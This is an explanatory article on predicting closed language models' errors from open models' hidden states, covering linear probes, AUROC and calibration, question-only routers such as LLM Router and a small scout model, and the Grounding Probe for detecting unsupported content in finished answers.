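# Predicting a closed AI model's errors from an open model's hidden states

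## What does it mean to read one model's errors off another model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sound equally fluent whether their answers are right or wrong. Companies run many of the strongest models as closed services, where customers send and receive text but nobody outside the company can inspect the computation in between. Other developers publish their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and record every intermediate number. In error prediction across models, a researcher gives a question to an open model, records its internal activity, and uses that record to estimate the chance that a closed model gets the same question wrong.

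The *target* is the closed model whose errors are to be predicted, and the *observer* is the open model used to predict them (papers also call the observer a predictor, encoder, verifier or surrogate). The technique matters to anyone who depends on a model they cannot open, such as a company deciding which answers a person should check, or an auditor who has only a paid account. Nothing in the observer's activity comes from inside the target, so how well the technique can work depends on how many of the target's errors other models would also be prone to make.

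### What a closed service exposes

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and emits text. The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights (the numbers set by training), the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are closed; GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are open-weight, with 743 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Closed models tend to be stronger. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, on a test of finding known flaws in research papers, GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the flaws and GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 51.5%. So an observer will often be weaker than its target, and the observers in published experiments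 are usually much smaller than GLM-5.3.

Some services return token probabilities along with the text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains the usual format, the logarithm of the probability, in which 0 means 100% and −0.028 means about 97%. These values are an easy way to gauge a model's confidence in its wording, but OpenAI warns in the same guide that a classification made with high confidence can still be wrong.

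Log-probabilities are becoming harder to get from closed models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not have. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, lists the log-probability field as always empty. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities when the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes log-probabilities over output tokens as the best that most widely used services offer. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that provides its internal states.

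Michaelov and colleagues sort the inferences an outsider can make about a model by how much access each one needs. A single output is enough to prove that a model can do something. Measuring how a closed model generally behaves is possible "only in principle", because the provider may change the model without notice. Explaining that behaviour by internal mechanisms is impossible from text alone. An observer probe belongs with the measurements of behaviour, because the hidden states it uses come from another model and its only information about the target is the target's past answers.

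A predictor fitted to a closed model's answers is therefore vulnerable to unannounced changes in that model, which can be large. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A predictor fitted to the March answers would have been out of date by summer. They also point out that a closed service combines the language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. This matters less here, because a user who wants to know whether the final answer is wrong doesn't need to know which part caused the error. However, the question that the open model reads contains no trace of an error that starts in, say, a failed web search.

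### Hidden states and probes

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates every list using the lists of earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Qwen2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, while the 14-billion-parameter version has 48 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. A fifty-token question produces 1,800 hidden states in the smaller model, so a researcher has to choose which to use. Common choices are the state at the last token of the question, when the model has read the whole question but not started its answer, or an average over many tokens at one layer.

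No single number in a hidden state has an obvious meaning. Researchers find out what the list as a whole encodes by training a *probe*, which *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes as a linear model trained on top of frozen representations. "Frozen" means that the language model itself does not change; training adjusts only the probe. The usual form is logistic regression:

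p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then converts w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and training had produced weights of 0.8 and 0.4 with b = −1. The total is 0.96 − 0.20 − 1 = −0.24, and the sigmoid of −0.24 is 0.44, so the probe gives a 44% risk of error.

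Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses the same formula to study how models reason, gives the standard reason: a linear probe is simple enough that it reads what a state encodes without learning the task itself. A larger network on top of the hidden states might work out the answer itself, so its success would reveal little about the observer.

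### The prediction problem

The target answers a question x with r. The label Y is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The observer produces a hidden state h(x) from the question alone, or h(x, r) from the question and answer together. An *observer probe* uses that hidden state to estimate p, the probability that Y = 1. Training sets the probe's weights w and bias b to minimize the sum of −log p over the wrong answers and −log(1 − p) over the right ones, usually with a penalty on large weights.

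Training the probe requires known values of Y, so someone must first send the target a large set of questions, collect its answers and grade them. This requires access to the target's answers but not to its internals. Once trained, the probe can score new questions without further grading. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a weaker open model to predict whether a stronger closed model's answers are correct. They recommend their probes only after these labels have been collected, and only for questions like those in the training set.

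The set of graded answers can be large. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used 15,090 answers marked by human annotators for training. The annotators marked any passage that the supplied source documents did not support, which is a narrower test than whether the answer is true. Y always depends on a grading rule of this kind. Michaelov and colleagues describe the results of software grading, whether by string matching or by another model, as brittle and noisy. A probe trained on noisy labels learns to predict the grader's mistakes along with the target's.

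Each weight in w corresponds to one number in a particular model's hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore tie each probe to one observer, one layer and one numerical precision. They expect a probe fitted on one observer to fail on another because the two models' hidden states are not aligned. Other work, such as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), trains a probe on one model and then transfers it to a second. The transferred probe must still read the second model's hidden states, which a closed service does not release. An observer probe reads the observer's hidden states instead, so it needs only text from the target.

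A *self-probe*, by contrast, reads the hidden states of the model whose errors it predicts. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built self-probes for open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, reading the hidden states after the question and before the first word of the answer. Only the developer could build a self-probe for a closed model. Self-probes are still a useful baseline, because on open models a researcher can train both kinds of probe and measure how much accuracy is lost by reading a different model's hidden states.

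### Before the answer or after it

Prediction is *question-only* when the observer reads x alone and *answer-reading* when it reads both x and r. Zhu and colleagues use question-only prediction, while Rathmayr and colleagues use answer-reading prediction. Rathmayr and colleagues' observer reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating any text. Their probe takes the average of the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens.

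A question-only probe can flag a risky question before anyone pays for the target's answer, so the question can go to a different model or a person instead. But many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. If the target is right on one run and wrong on the next, h(x) is identical for both, and so is the score. The probe can therefore learn at most how often the target fails on questions of this sort. An answer-reading probe can in principle distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, because the text it reads contains the wrong date or the unsupported sentence.

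The same division exists for predictors that are not probes. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B (trained them further, changing their weights), to predict their own correctness and each other's, with and without the response in view. In 2023, researchers had already substituted an open model's output probabilities for a closed model's missing ones, without reading any hidden states.

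### Ranking answers and estimating a rate

A company that can check only one answer in ten wants the probe's scores to put the riskiest answers at the top of the list. An auditor may want to use the scores to estimate the *base rate* of errors, which is the share of all answers in that workload that are wrong. A probe can rank answers well and still estimate the base rate badly.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Take five graded answers:

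| Answer | Risk score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. A outscores B, D and E. C outscores D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute when errors are rare. If the target is wrong 10% of the time, a probe that labels every answer as correct is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

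A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training answers, so its AUROC is informative only on questions held back from training. Before Rathmayr and colleagues limited how closely the probe could fit its training data, their largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on that data and 0.801 on new answers. Pooling answers from several models can also inflate AUROC. The six models whose answers they tested produced unsupported content at rates from 9.3% to 55.8%, and a probe can raise the pooled figure just by giving higher scores to answers from the models that produce more of it. Their largest observer reached 0.894 with all six models pooled, but averaged 0.857 when they scored each model's answers separately.

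Halving all the scores in the table leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but lowers the average score from 0.52 to 0.26, while the true share of errors remains 0.40. To estimate an error rate, the scores must also be accurate as probabilities, a property called *calibration*. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the alignment between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a probe gives ten answers a risk of 0.2 and ten others a risk of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated on this set when two of the first ten and seven of the second ten are wrong. Its average score, 0.45, then matches the error rate of nine in twenty.

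Suppose the target moves to an easier workload. The probe assigns the same scores, ten of each, but only one answer in the first group and four in the second are now wrong. The average score is still 0.45, while the true error rate is 0.25, so an auditor relying on the average would overstate the errors by 80%. The ranking is only slightly worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.75 to 0.70 when ties count as half. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between predicted and observed error rates across groups of similar scores. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.3, so the expected calibration error is 0.2.

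Real probes show a milder version of this. Rathmayr and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.073 to 0.088 over all their test answers, 34.9% of which contained unsupported content. Within single task types, where that share ranged from 17.8% to 64.3%, the error was as high as 0.121. They advise anyone whose base rate differs from the training data's to set a new threshold for raising an alarm. Choosing one well requires grading some of the new answers first.

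## Can an open model tell in advance which questions a closed model will get wrong?

Several research groups have used an open model's hidden states to predict whether another model will answer a question correctly. When the new questions resemble the training questions, the predictions are clearly better than chance, but how much better depends heavily on the kind of question. AUROC can exceed 0.8 on trivia and fall below 0.65 on exam questions.

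### Building the probe

The first step is to send the target model a set of training questions and grade its answers. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) sent 14,469 questions to each of nine models, including the closed models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions, graded against the answer key), LiveCodeBench (programming problems, graded by running the code) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions, graded by GPT-4o). In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) used only a few hundred training questions per benchmark but usually put each one to a model between two and sixteen times, which shows whether the model gets it wrong every time or only occasionally.

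Next, the researcher runs each question once through the observer. Engineers call this pass the *prefill* because the model processes the whole prompt before it generates anything. The pass takes little compute because the observer doesn't have to write an answer. Milios and Pal's observer, a 4-billion-parameter model, takes 19 to 28 milliseconds per question on one H100, a common data-centre chip.

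The researcher must then choose a token position and a layer. Varshney and colleagues compared the last token's state with an average over all tokens and searched the upper half of the observer's layers. In the self-probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, predictive power levelled off in the intermediate layers, so the final layer is not necessarily the best. Milios and Pal avoided choosing a single position and layer by joining the last-token state and the average state from eight layers into one long list.

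To fit the probe, Varshney and colleagues first compress each hidden state to between 50 and 300 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. A logistic regression on those numbers gives the probability that the target will be right. They then test the probe on the 15% of questions they held back from the start. The choice of layer, the compression and the penalty on large weights must all use only the other 85%, or the test score will be too high.

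The same method works for self-probes, but much of the signal can lie in the question itself. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports linear self-probes for two small mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85. A classifier that saw only which words the problem contained reached 0.76 to 0.77, so the wording alone was enough for most of the improvement over chance. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the word classifier reached only 0.54 to 0.58, while the self-probes reached 0.72 to 0.78.

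### Weak-to-strong confidence prediction

*Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop paper, reported that smaller, weaker models could predict "with high accuracy" whether a frontier model would answer a factual question correctly. Two years later, the same four researchers published a much larger study with more cautious conclusions (Zhu and colleagues). They tested fifteen open observers against two stronger target models on six question-answering benchmarks.

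With Llama3-8b, a small model from Meta, as the observer, the probe reached an AUROC of 83.4% on TriviaQA and 64.3% on MMLU. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions with short answers, while MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The format may account for part of the difference, because a target that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will still guess correctly about a quarter of the time, and nothing in the question shows which guesses will be correct. Hard trivia questions also tend to be easier to recognize, because they mention an obscure person or place. Zhu and colleagues found an even weaker signal on benchmarks heavy in reasoning, such as SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines.

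Across the group's fifteen observers, size alone did not determine how well an observer predicted the target's errors. Performance depended more on what the group calls representational compatibility between the observer's embeddings (its hidden states, used as a summary of the question) and the target's correctness. In a CV, Zhu (2026) describes the same finding as alignment between the weak model's embeddings and the strong model's decision boundaries. Each question is a point in the observer's hidden-state space, and an observer suits a target if the questions the target gets wrong lie mostly on one side of a flat boundary. A large model could contain far more knowledge than a small one and still place easy and hard questions close together because they share a topic.

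Calling an observer compatible in this sense is nearly the same as saying that its probe succeeds, since a linear probe succeeds exactly when such a boundary exists. Compatibility therefore doesn't explain why one observer has the right geometry and another lacks it. In practice, someone choosing an observer can't go by parameter count and has to try several on the target's graded answers.

The signal persisted when the researchers changed how the target picks its tokens, the balance of right and wrong answers, or how they combined the observer's hidden states. But probes trained on one benchmark transferred poorly to the others, so a good score on trivia is no reason to trust the same probe on exam questions. By contrast, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' self-probes, trained on trivia, transferred to other factual datasets but were weaker on mathematical reasoning.

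### What 83% and 64% mean for someone checking answers

Suppose a reviewer has time to check some of 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many errors the reviewer will find, because two probes with the same AUROC can put different numbers of errors at the top of the list. A standard simplification is to assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how far apart the curves are, and the expected number of errors found can be calculated from that.

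| | AUROC 0.834 | AUROC 0.643 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 100 riskiest answers | 69 | 37 | 20 |
| Errors among the 200 riskiest answers | 112 | 66 | 40 |
| Answers to check to find 180 of the 200 errors | about 550 | about 800 | 900 |

The probe that scores 0.834 is useful when a reviewer can check only a small share of the answers. More than two in three of the first hundred answers checked would be wrong, compared with one in five in a random sample. With the probe that scores 0.643, the reviewer still finds nearly twice as many errors per hour as by picking answers at random, which may justify the compute for one pass through a small model. With either probe, far too many errors remain for the unchecked answers to be trusted. Even the better probe leaves 88 errors among the 800 answers outside the riskiest 200, and a reviewer using it would have to check more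 than half of all the answers to find nine in ten errors.

The same example applies to *selective answering*, in which a system answers only the questions that look safe. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If the system withholds the riskiest 200 questions, accuracy on the remaining 800 rises from 80% to 89% with the better probe and to 83% with the weaker one. Zhu and colleagues report that their probes improved selective accuracy by up to 17.9%. The gain depends on how many questions the system may withhold and how many errors the target model makes, so a target that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve.

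### Choosing a model by its predicted chance of success

A withheld question can go to another model, which may get it right. A *router* is a program that picks one model for each question from a pool of candidates. Most earlier routers looked only at the text of the question, or at an embedding made for text search. Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia use an open observer's prefill to predict whether each candidate, including closed models, will succeed. They describe separating the observer from the target as their key idea.

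For each candidate k and question q, their router computes a score:

s = λ·p − (1 − λ)·C

Here p is the predicted probability that candidate k answers q correctly, C is the candidate's estimated cost scaled from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost. The router sends the question to the candidate with the highest score. At λ = 1, cost has no effect and the router picks the candidate with the highest p.

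To find an informative layer, the group measures how well each one separates the questions a target gets right from those it gets wrong. Their measure is Fisher separability:

J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

The vectors μ₁ and μ₀ are the average compressed hidden states for questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The numerator is the squared distance between those averages, and the denominator is the sum of the total variance within each group (tr Σ). J is large when the two groups are far apart and each is tightly clustered, so it is one way to measure the kind of compatibility that Zhu and colleagues describe. Varshney and colleagues compute J for each layer on the training questions and keep the layer where it is highest.

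Across six observers and three pools of targets, choosing the layer by J instead of at random from the upper half raised the average AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.021. The choice of observer mattered far more. The table gives AUROCs for the eight clearly identified closed targets, using the best and one of the weakest of the six observers. The last column shows the strongest text-only method, a network that takes a text embedding of the question as input. The group tried more than 1,300 text-only configurations.

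| Closed target | Observer: Qwen3.5-122B | Observer: Nemotron Nano 30B | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.846 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5 | 0.844 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.849 | 0.779 | 0.780 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.859 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.781 |

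The observer figures come from cross-validation (repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest) and the text-only figures come from a separate test set, so differences of about 0.01 mean little. The better observer's advantage is larger, between 0.03 and 0.07 on every row. With Nemotron Nano as the observer, the text-only network does as well or better on all eight targets, so hidden states don't always predict errors better than a text embedding does.

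These results also support the finding about size. Qwen3.5-35B came within 0.01 of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at predicting the errors of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On the same three targets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did slightly better than the company's gpt-oss-120b, which is six times larger.

Some of the target models were open, which allowed a comparison with probes on their own hidden states. For gpt-oss-120b, a probe on its own states scored 0.804 and a probe on Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.862. For Nemotron Nano, the scores were 0.750 and 0.883. The Qwen probe may do better because Qwen represents a question's difficulty in a form that a linear probe can easily pick up. Difficulty would then account for most of what any of these probes predict, since different models tend to fail on the same questions. This explanation is more likely than Qwen's states holding more information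 about Nemotron Nano's particular errors than Nemotron Nano's own states do. Varshney and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and doesn't identify a mechanism.

The mixture of benchmarks probably inflates all these figures. MMLU-Pro questions are much easier for current models than those from Humanity's Last Exam. When trained on all three benchmarks, the router got 89% of held-out MMLU-Pro questions right but only 44% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. A probe could therefore rank many pairs correctly just by recognising which benchmark each question came from. In their harshest test, the group removed this advantage by training without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam and then testing on 1,225 of them. The average AUROC across targets was 0.637, about what Zhu and colleagues found on MMLU, while no text-only method exceeded 0.554.

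### Training on many targets at once

The full router replaces separate linear probes with one small neural network, SharedTrunkNet. It takes the combined compressed hidden states selected for each target and outputs a success probability for every target. During training, an error in predicting any target's label adjusts the shared part of the network, so a question that one model gets wrong also informs the estimates for the others. Joint training also keeps the probabilities on a common scale, which the router needs because it compares them directly. The researchers train ten copies from different random starting points and average the best five.

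SharedTrunkNet's added complexity improves the ranking only slightly. In the pool of eleven large models, it averaged an AUROC of 0.856, against 0.850 for linear probes on Qwen3.5-122B. In the pool of nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer GPT models, the averages were 0.882 and 0.873. For a single closed model, a linear probe on a well-chosen observer performs nearly as well.

The predictions' usefulness for routing varied more than one would expect from the AUROCs. In the eleven-model pool, the best single model was right 65.4% of the time. An ideal router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one, would be right 89.3% of the time. SharedTrunkNet gained 10.9 percentage points over the best single model, or 45.6% of the possible improvement, and cost 74.3% less than sending every question to the most expensive model. The best text-only router gained 8.3 points.

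In the nine-model pool, the gains were 1.2 points for SharedTrunkNet and 1.1 for the best text-only router, although SharedTrunkNet's average AUROC was 0.07 higher. All nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions and all nine were wrong on 12.8%, so the choice of model mattered for only about a third of them. Predicting errors helps a router only on questions where the models differ. AUROC is more relevant to someone checking a single model's answers, for whom it is just as useful to know which questions every model gets wrong. Later critics of routing have asked whether even the larger gains come mostly from recognising the type of task.

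### Predicting success and length from a small scout

Milios and Pal use a much smaller observer, Qwen3-4B, which they call the scout. From a single prefill, they predict whether each candidate model will answer correctly and how many tokens it will write. Length matters because services charge by the token, and a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate work before answering, may write over a hundred times more on one programming problem than on another. Varshney and colleagues had used each model's median output length to estimate its cost on every question.

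The five candidates were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and deepseek-v4-flash. All are open-weight, but Milios and Pal called them through a paid service and used only their outputs, so the method needs no more access than a closed model gives. For each candidate, they fitted a logistic regression to predict success and a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the output length. The router picks the candidate that maximises V·p − c, where V is the value of a correct answer in dollars, p is the predicted chance of success and c is the predicted cost.

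The comparison held accuracy equal across routers and used nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. On eight of them, predicting length question by question cut spending by 9% to 33% relative to pricing each model at its median length. Knowing the actual length in advance would have saved 29% to 61%. The scout's length probe was ahead of the alternatives in 69 of 72 comparisons, 50 of them statistically significant. The alternatives included text embeddings, simple features of the prompt and several published routers.

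These savings provide little evidence about error prediction, because in nearly all the comparisons both sides used the same predictions of success and differed only in how they estimated cost. A long predicted answer is also an unreliable warning of an error. A problem's difficulty, measured by how often the other candidates solved it, explained about half of the variation in a model's (log) output length on LiveCodeBench and two other benchmarks, but less than a fifth on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

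The evidence for predicting success is more modest and comes from control experiments. Milios and Pal took a published router that estimates each question's difficulty and replaced its fine-tuned text model with the scout's hidden states. The AUROC for success rose on all nine benchmarks, from a range of 0.52–0.73 to 0.55–0.81. The scout also predicted success better than a text-embedding model of the same size on every benchmark. These AUROCs were calculated within each benchmark, where recognising a question's source doesn't help, and the lowest are barely above chance.

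Milios and Pal also rebuilt Varshney and colleagues' success predictor, including its layer search and averaged neural networks, and compared it with their own plain logistic regressions on five benchmarks. The two methods tied on four. On the fifth, SuperGPQA, the more elaborate method did better, but neither predicted success well. Zhu and colleagues had also found SuperGPQA difficult with different observers and targets, which suggests that the questions, rather than one particular pairing of models, make success hard to predict.

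The most useful experiment for an outsider with few graded answers is Milios and Pal's test of adding a new model to the pool. They average the success scores that the existing probes give a question for the other candidates, then fit a two-parameter logistic curve from that average to the new model's results. This avoids training a new probe with thousands of weights. In effect, it assumes that the new model finds the same questions hard and adjusts for how strong it is overall. A similar one-parameter adjustment handles length. With ten labelled problems from the new model, the router still saved 19% to 27% of spending on four benchmarks and 9.7% on a fifth. Part of that saving comes from length, so it doesn't measure the success curve alone, but it suggests that a user can reuse much of the work done on one target for the next.

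Larger open models did not consistently save more. Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters produced similar savings on the three benchmarks tested, and above 4 billion parameters the extra computing cost more than it saved.

When Milios and Pal set the router to ignore cost and choose the model most likely to succeed, it scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the most accurate single candidate on seven of the nine benchmarks. One model, deepseek-v4-flash, was the best or within 1.6 points of the best on every benchmark, so the router could beat the best candidate only by identifying the few questions that deepseek-v4-flash would get wrong and another candidate would get right. The scout's success probes were not accurate enough to identify those questions.

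## Can an open model's hidden states show that a closed model's finished answer is wrong?

An observer that reads the target's finished answer has more information than one that reads only the question. Since 2025, several groups have found that an observer's hidden states, computed as it reads the answer, help separate another model's right answers from its wrong ones. Few of these groups tested closed targets, and the closed targets they tested are old.

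An answer can be wrong because it is unfaithful or because it is not factual, a distinction Belikova and Rykov (2026) draw in *Mycelium*, a review of how researchers test detectors of false or unsupported output. An answer is faithful if the documents supplied with the question support it, and factual if it agrees with what is known about the world. Suppose a company handbook gives a notice period of 30 days, but the law has since changed it to 60. The answer "30 days" is then faithful but not factual, and "60 days" is the reverse. An observer can check faithfulness by comparing the answer with the documents in its input, but it can check factuality only if it learned the relevant facts in training.

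### How the Grounding Probe works

The Grounding Probe, which Rathmayr and colleagues published in October 2026, checks whether an answer is faithful to its source material. They designed it for systems that look up documents and have a model answer from them. They trained it on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which six models answered questions, wrote summaries and turned structured records into prose. An answer counts as wrong if it contains at least one unsupported passage.

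The observer processes the documents, question and answer in a single pass, and the researchers average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one middle layer. They rescale each number in that average to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training set, compress the result to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, and fit a logistic regression to those.

The steps before the final sigmoid are all linear, so they combine into one weight for each number in the averaged hidden state, plus a constant. Computing the score takes less than half a millisecond. Nearly all the time is spent on the observer's forward pass, which takes from 60 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter model to 198 for a 14-billion one on an A100, an older data-centre chip.

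Averaging the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens helps because an unsupported claim can appear anywhere in the answer. The average leaves out the document and question tokens, which are the same whether or not the answer is faithful. In a test with 5,000 training answers, averaging gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803 across four observers, while using only the second-last token of the answer gave 0.632 to 0.703. Using the last token before the answer gave about 0.52, close to chance, because the observer had not yet processed any of the answer.

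The best layers were just past the middle of each network. Reading the final layer instead lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, probably because the last layers mostly help choose the next word. Similarly, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* that when open models were asked to judge answers, the judgement was already readable in the intermediate layers. Later layers mixed it with information about how the prompt required the model to word its reply.

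Compression keeps the probe from memorising its training data. Without it, the probe would have up to one weight for every three training answers. Reducing the hidden states to 512 components raised the AUROC on new answers by 0.028 to 0.102, depending on the observer, and cut the gap between training and test scores to about 0.01. Anything from 256 to 1,024 components worked about as well. A stronger penalty on large weights, without compression, did slightly better (0.886 to 0.900), but this requires searching for the right penalty.

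The kind of training label seems to have mattered more than the number of labels. The researchers also trained probes on 100,000 to 428,619 answers graded for correctness, with no documents supplied. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, while probes trained on a much smaller set of faithfulness labels, which record whether the documents support the answer, scored 0.879 to 0.894. The two set-ups differed in other ways, and a fairer comparison narrowed the gap to between 0.080 and 0.208.

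### Results on each target

The four observers (Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B) scored from 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 held-out answers from all six targets together. The table shows results on each target for Qwen2.5 14B, which did best.

| Target | Answers with unsupported content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
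| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| All six pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 |

The two closed targets, both GPT models, have the lowest AUROCs, 0.811 and 0.824. Both are well below the pooled figure, which is inflated because error rates differ between targets. The pooled figure compares unsupported answers with supported ones, and both answers come from the same target in only 14% of these pairs. The GPT models wrote 46% of the supported answers but only 9% of the unsupported ones, so in 42% of the pairs the unsupported answer comes from an open model and the supported one from a GPT model. A score that only distinguished the GPT models' writing from the rest would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.68, but exactly 0.5 on each target separately. Such differences don't help someone checking a single closed model, so the separate figures for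 the closed targets are the relevant ones.

Even those two figures are rough. GPT-4 produced only 42 unsupported answers in the test set, so scoring a handful of them differently would change its AUROC noticeably, and when so few answers are wrong, false alarms can easily outnumber the errors caught. The figures for single targets also mix three tasks with very different rates of unsupported content, so an observer can score higher by recognising the task. Summarisation was the hardest task for every observer, with AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838. Answer length explains little of the result. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, but when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the pooled figure fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

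The probe was trained on answers from all six targets, but an auditor of a new model would have no training answers from that model. To estimate the effect of lacking them, Rathmayr and colleagues refitted the probe with one target left out at a time. The average AUROC didn't fall, but the training set still contained the other five models' answers about the same documents. When they removed those documents as well, the average change in AUROC was −0.003, with an interval of −0.018 to +0.013 across the six targets. They conclude that AUROC is at most about 0.02 lower for an unseen target.

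That bound applies to a new target that resembles the old ones. All six models date from 2023, and most have a close relative in the set. For example, the training data still includes GPT-3.5-turbo when GPT-4 is left out, and the 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2 when the 13B version is left out. A model from 2026 may make rarer and subtler errors, and this experiment doesn't measure how well the probe would find them.

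### Asking the observer instead

A simpler method is to ask the observer whether the documents support the answer. Rathmayr and colleagues tried this with the same four observers, using the probability of "Yes" as the risk score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, and the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher for every observer. However, they wrote only one prompt and did not adapt it to each model. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC of 0.418 is worse than chance, which suggests that the prompt suited that model badly.

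Jang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the wording of the question can account for much of such a gap between replies and hidden states. They had four open models judge their own answers to trivia, exam and mathematics questions. With an ordinary yes-or-no question, the models' replies had an average AUROC of 0.788, and a linear probe on the hidden states had 0.815. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the replies' AUROC fell to 0.665, while a probe fitted to the new wording still reached 0.805. When the task was to decide whether a short passage implies a statement, which is closer to checking documents, replies and hidden states scored almost the same under the ordinary wording (0.864 and 0.866).

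So hidden states may help more by being reliable when a prompt is badly worded than by providing extra information. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) goes further, concluding that small models keep strong evaluative signals in their internal representations even when the text they generate is poor. Asking the model to judge an answer can also improve its hidden states. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the probe's AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the answer and 0.812 after the model read a request to judge it. The Grounding Probe's observer gets no such request, which may reduce its accuracy somewhat.

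### Other data and earlier detectors

Rathmayr and colleagues also applied their probes, without retraining, to HaluEval, a collection of question answering, dialogue and summaries. Depending on the observer, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The range was lowest for summaries even though RAGTruth contains summaries and no dialogue, so training on summaries from one source evidently helped little with summaries from another.

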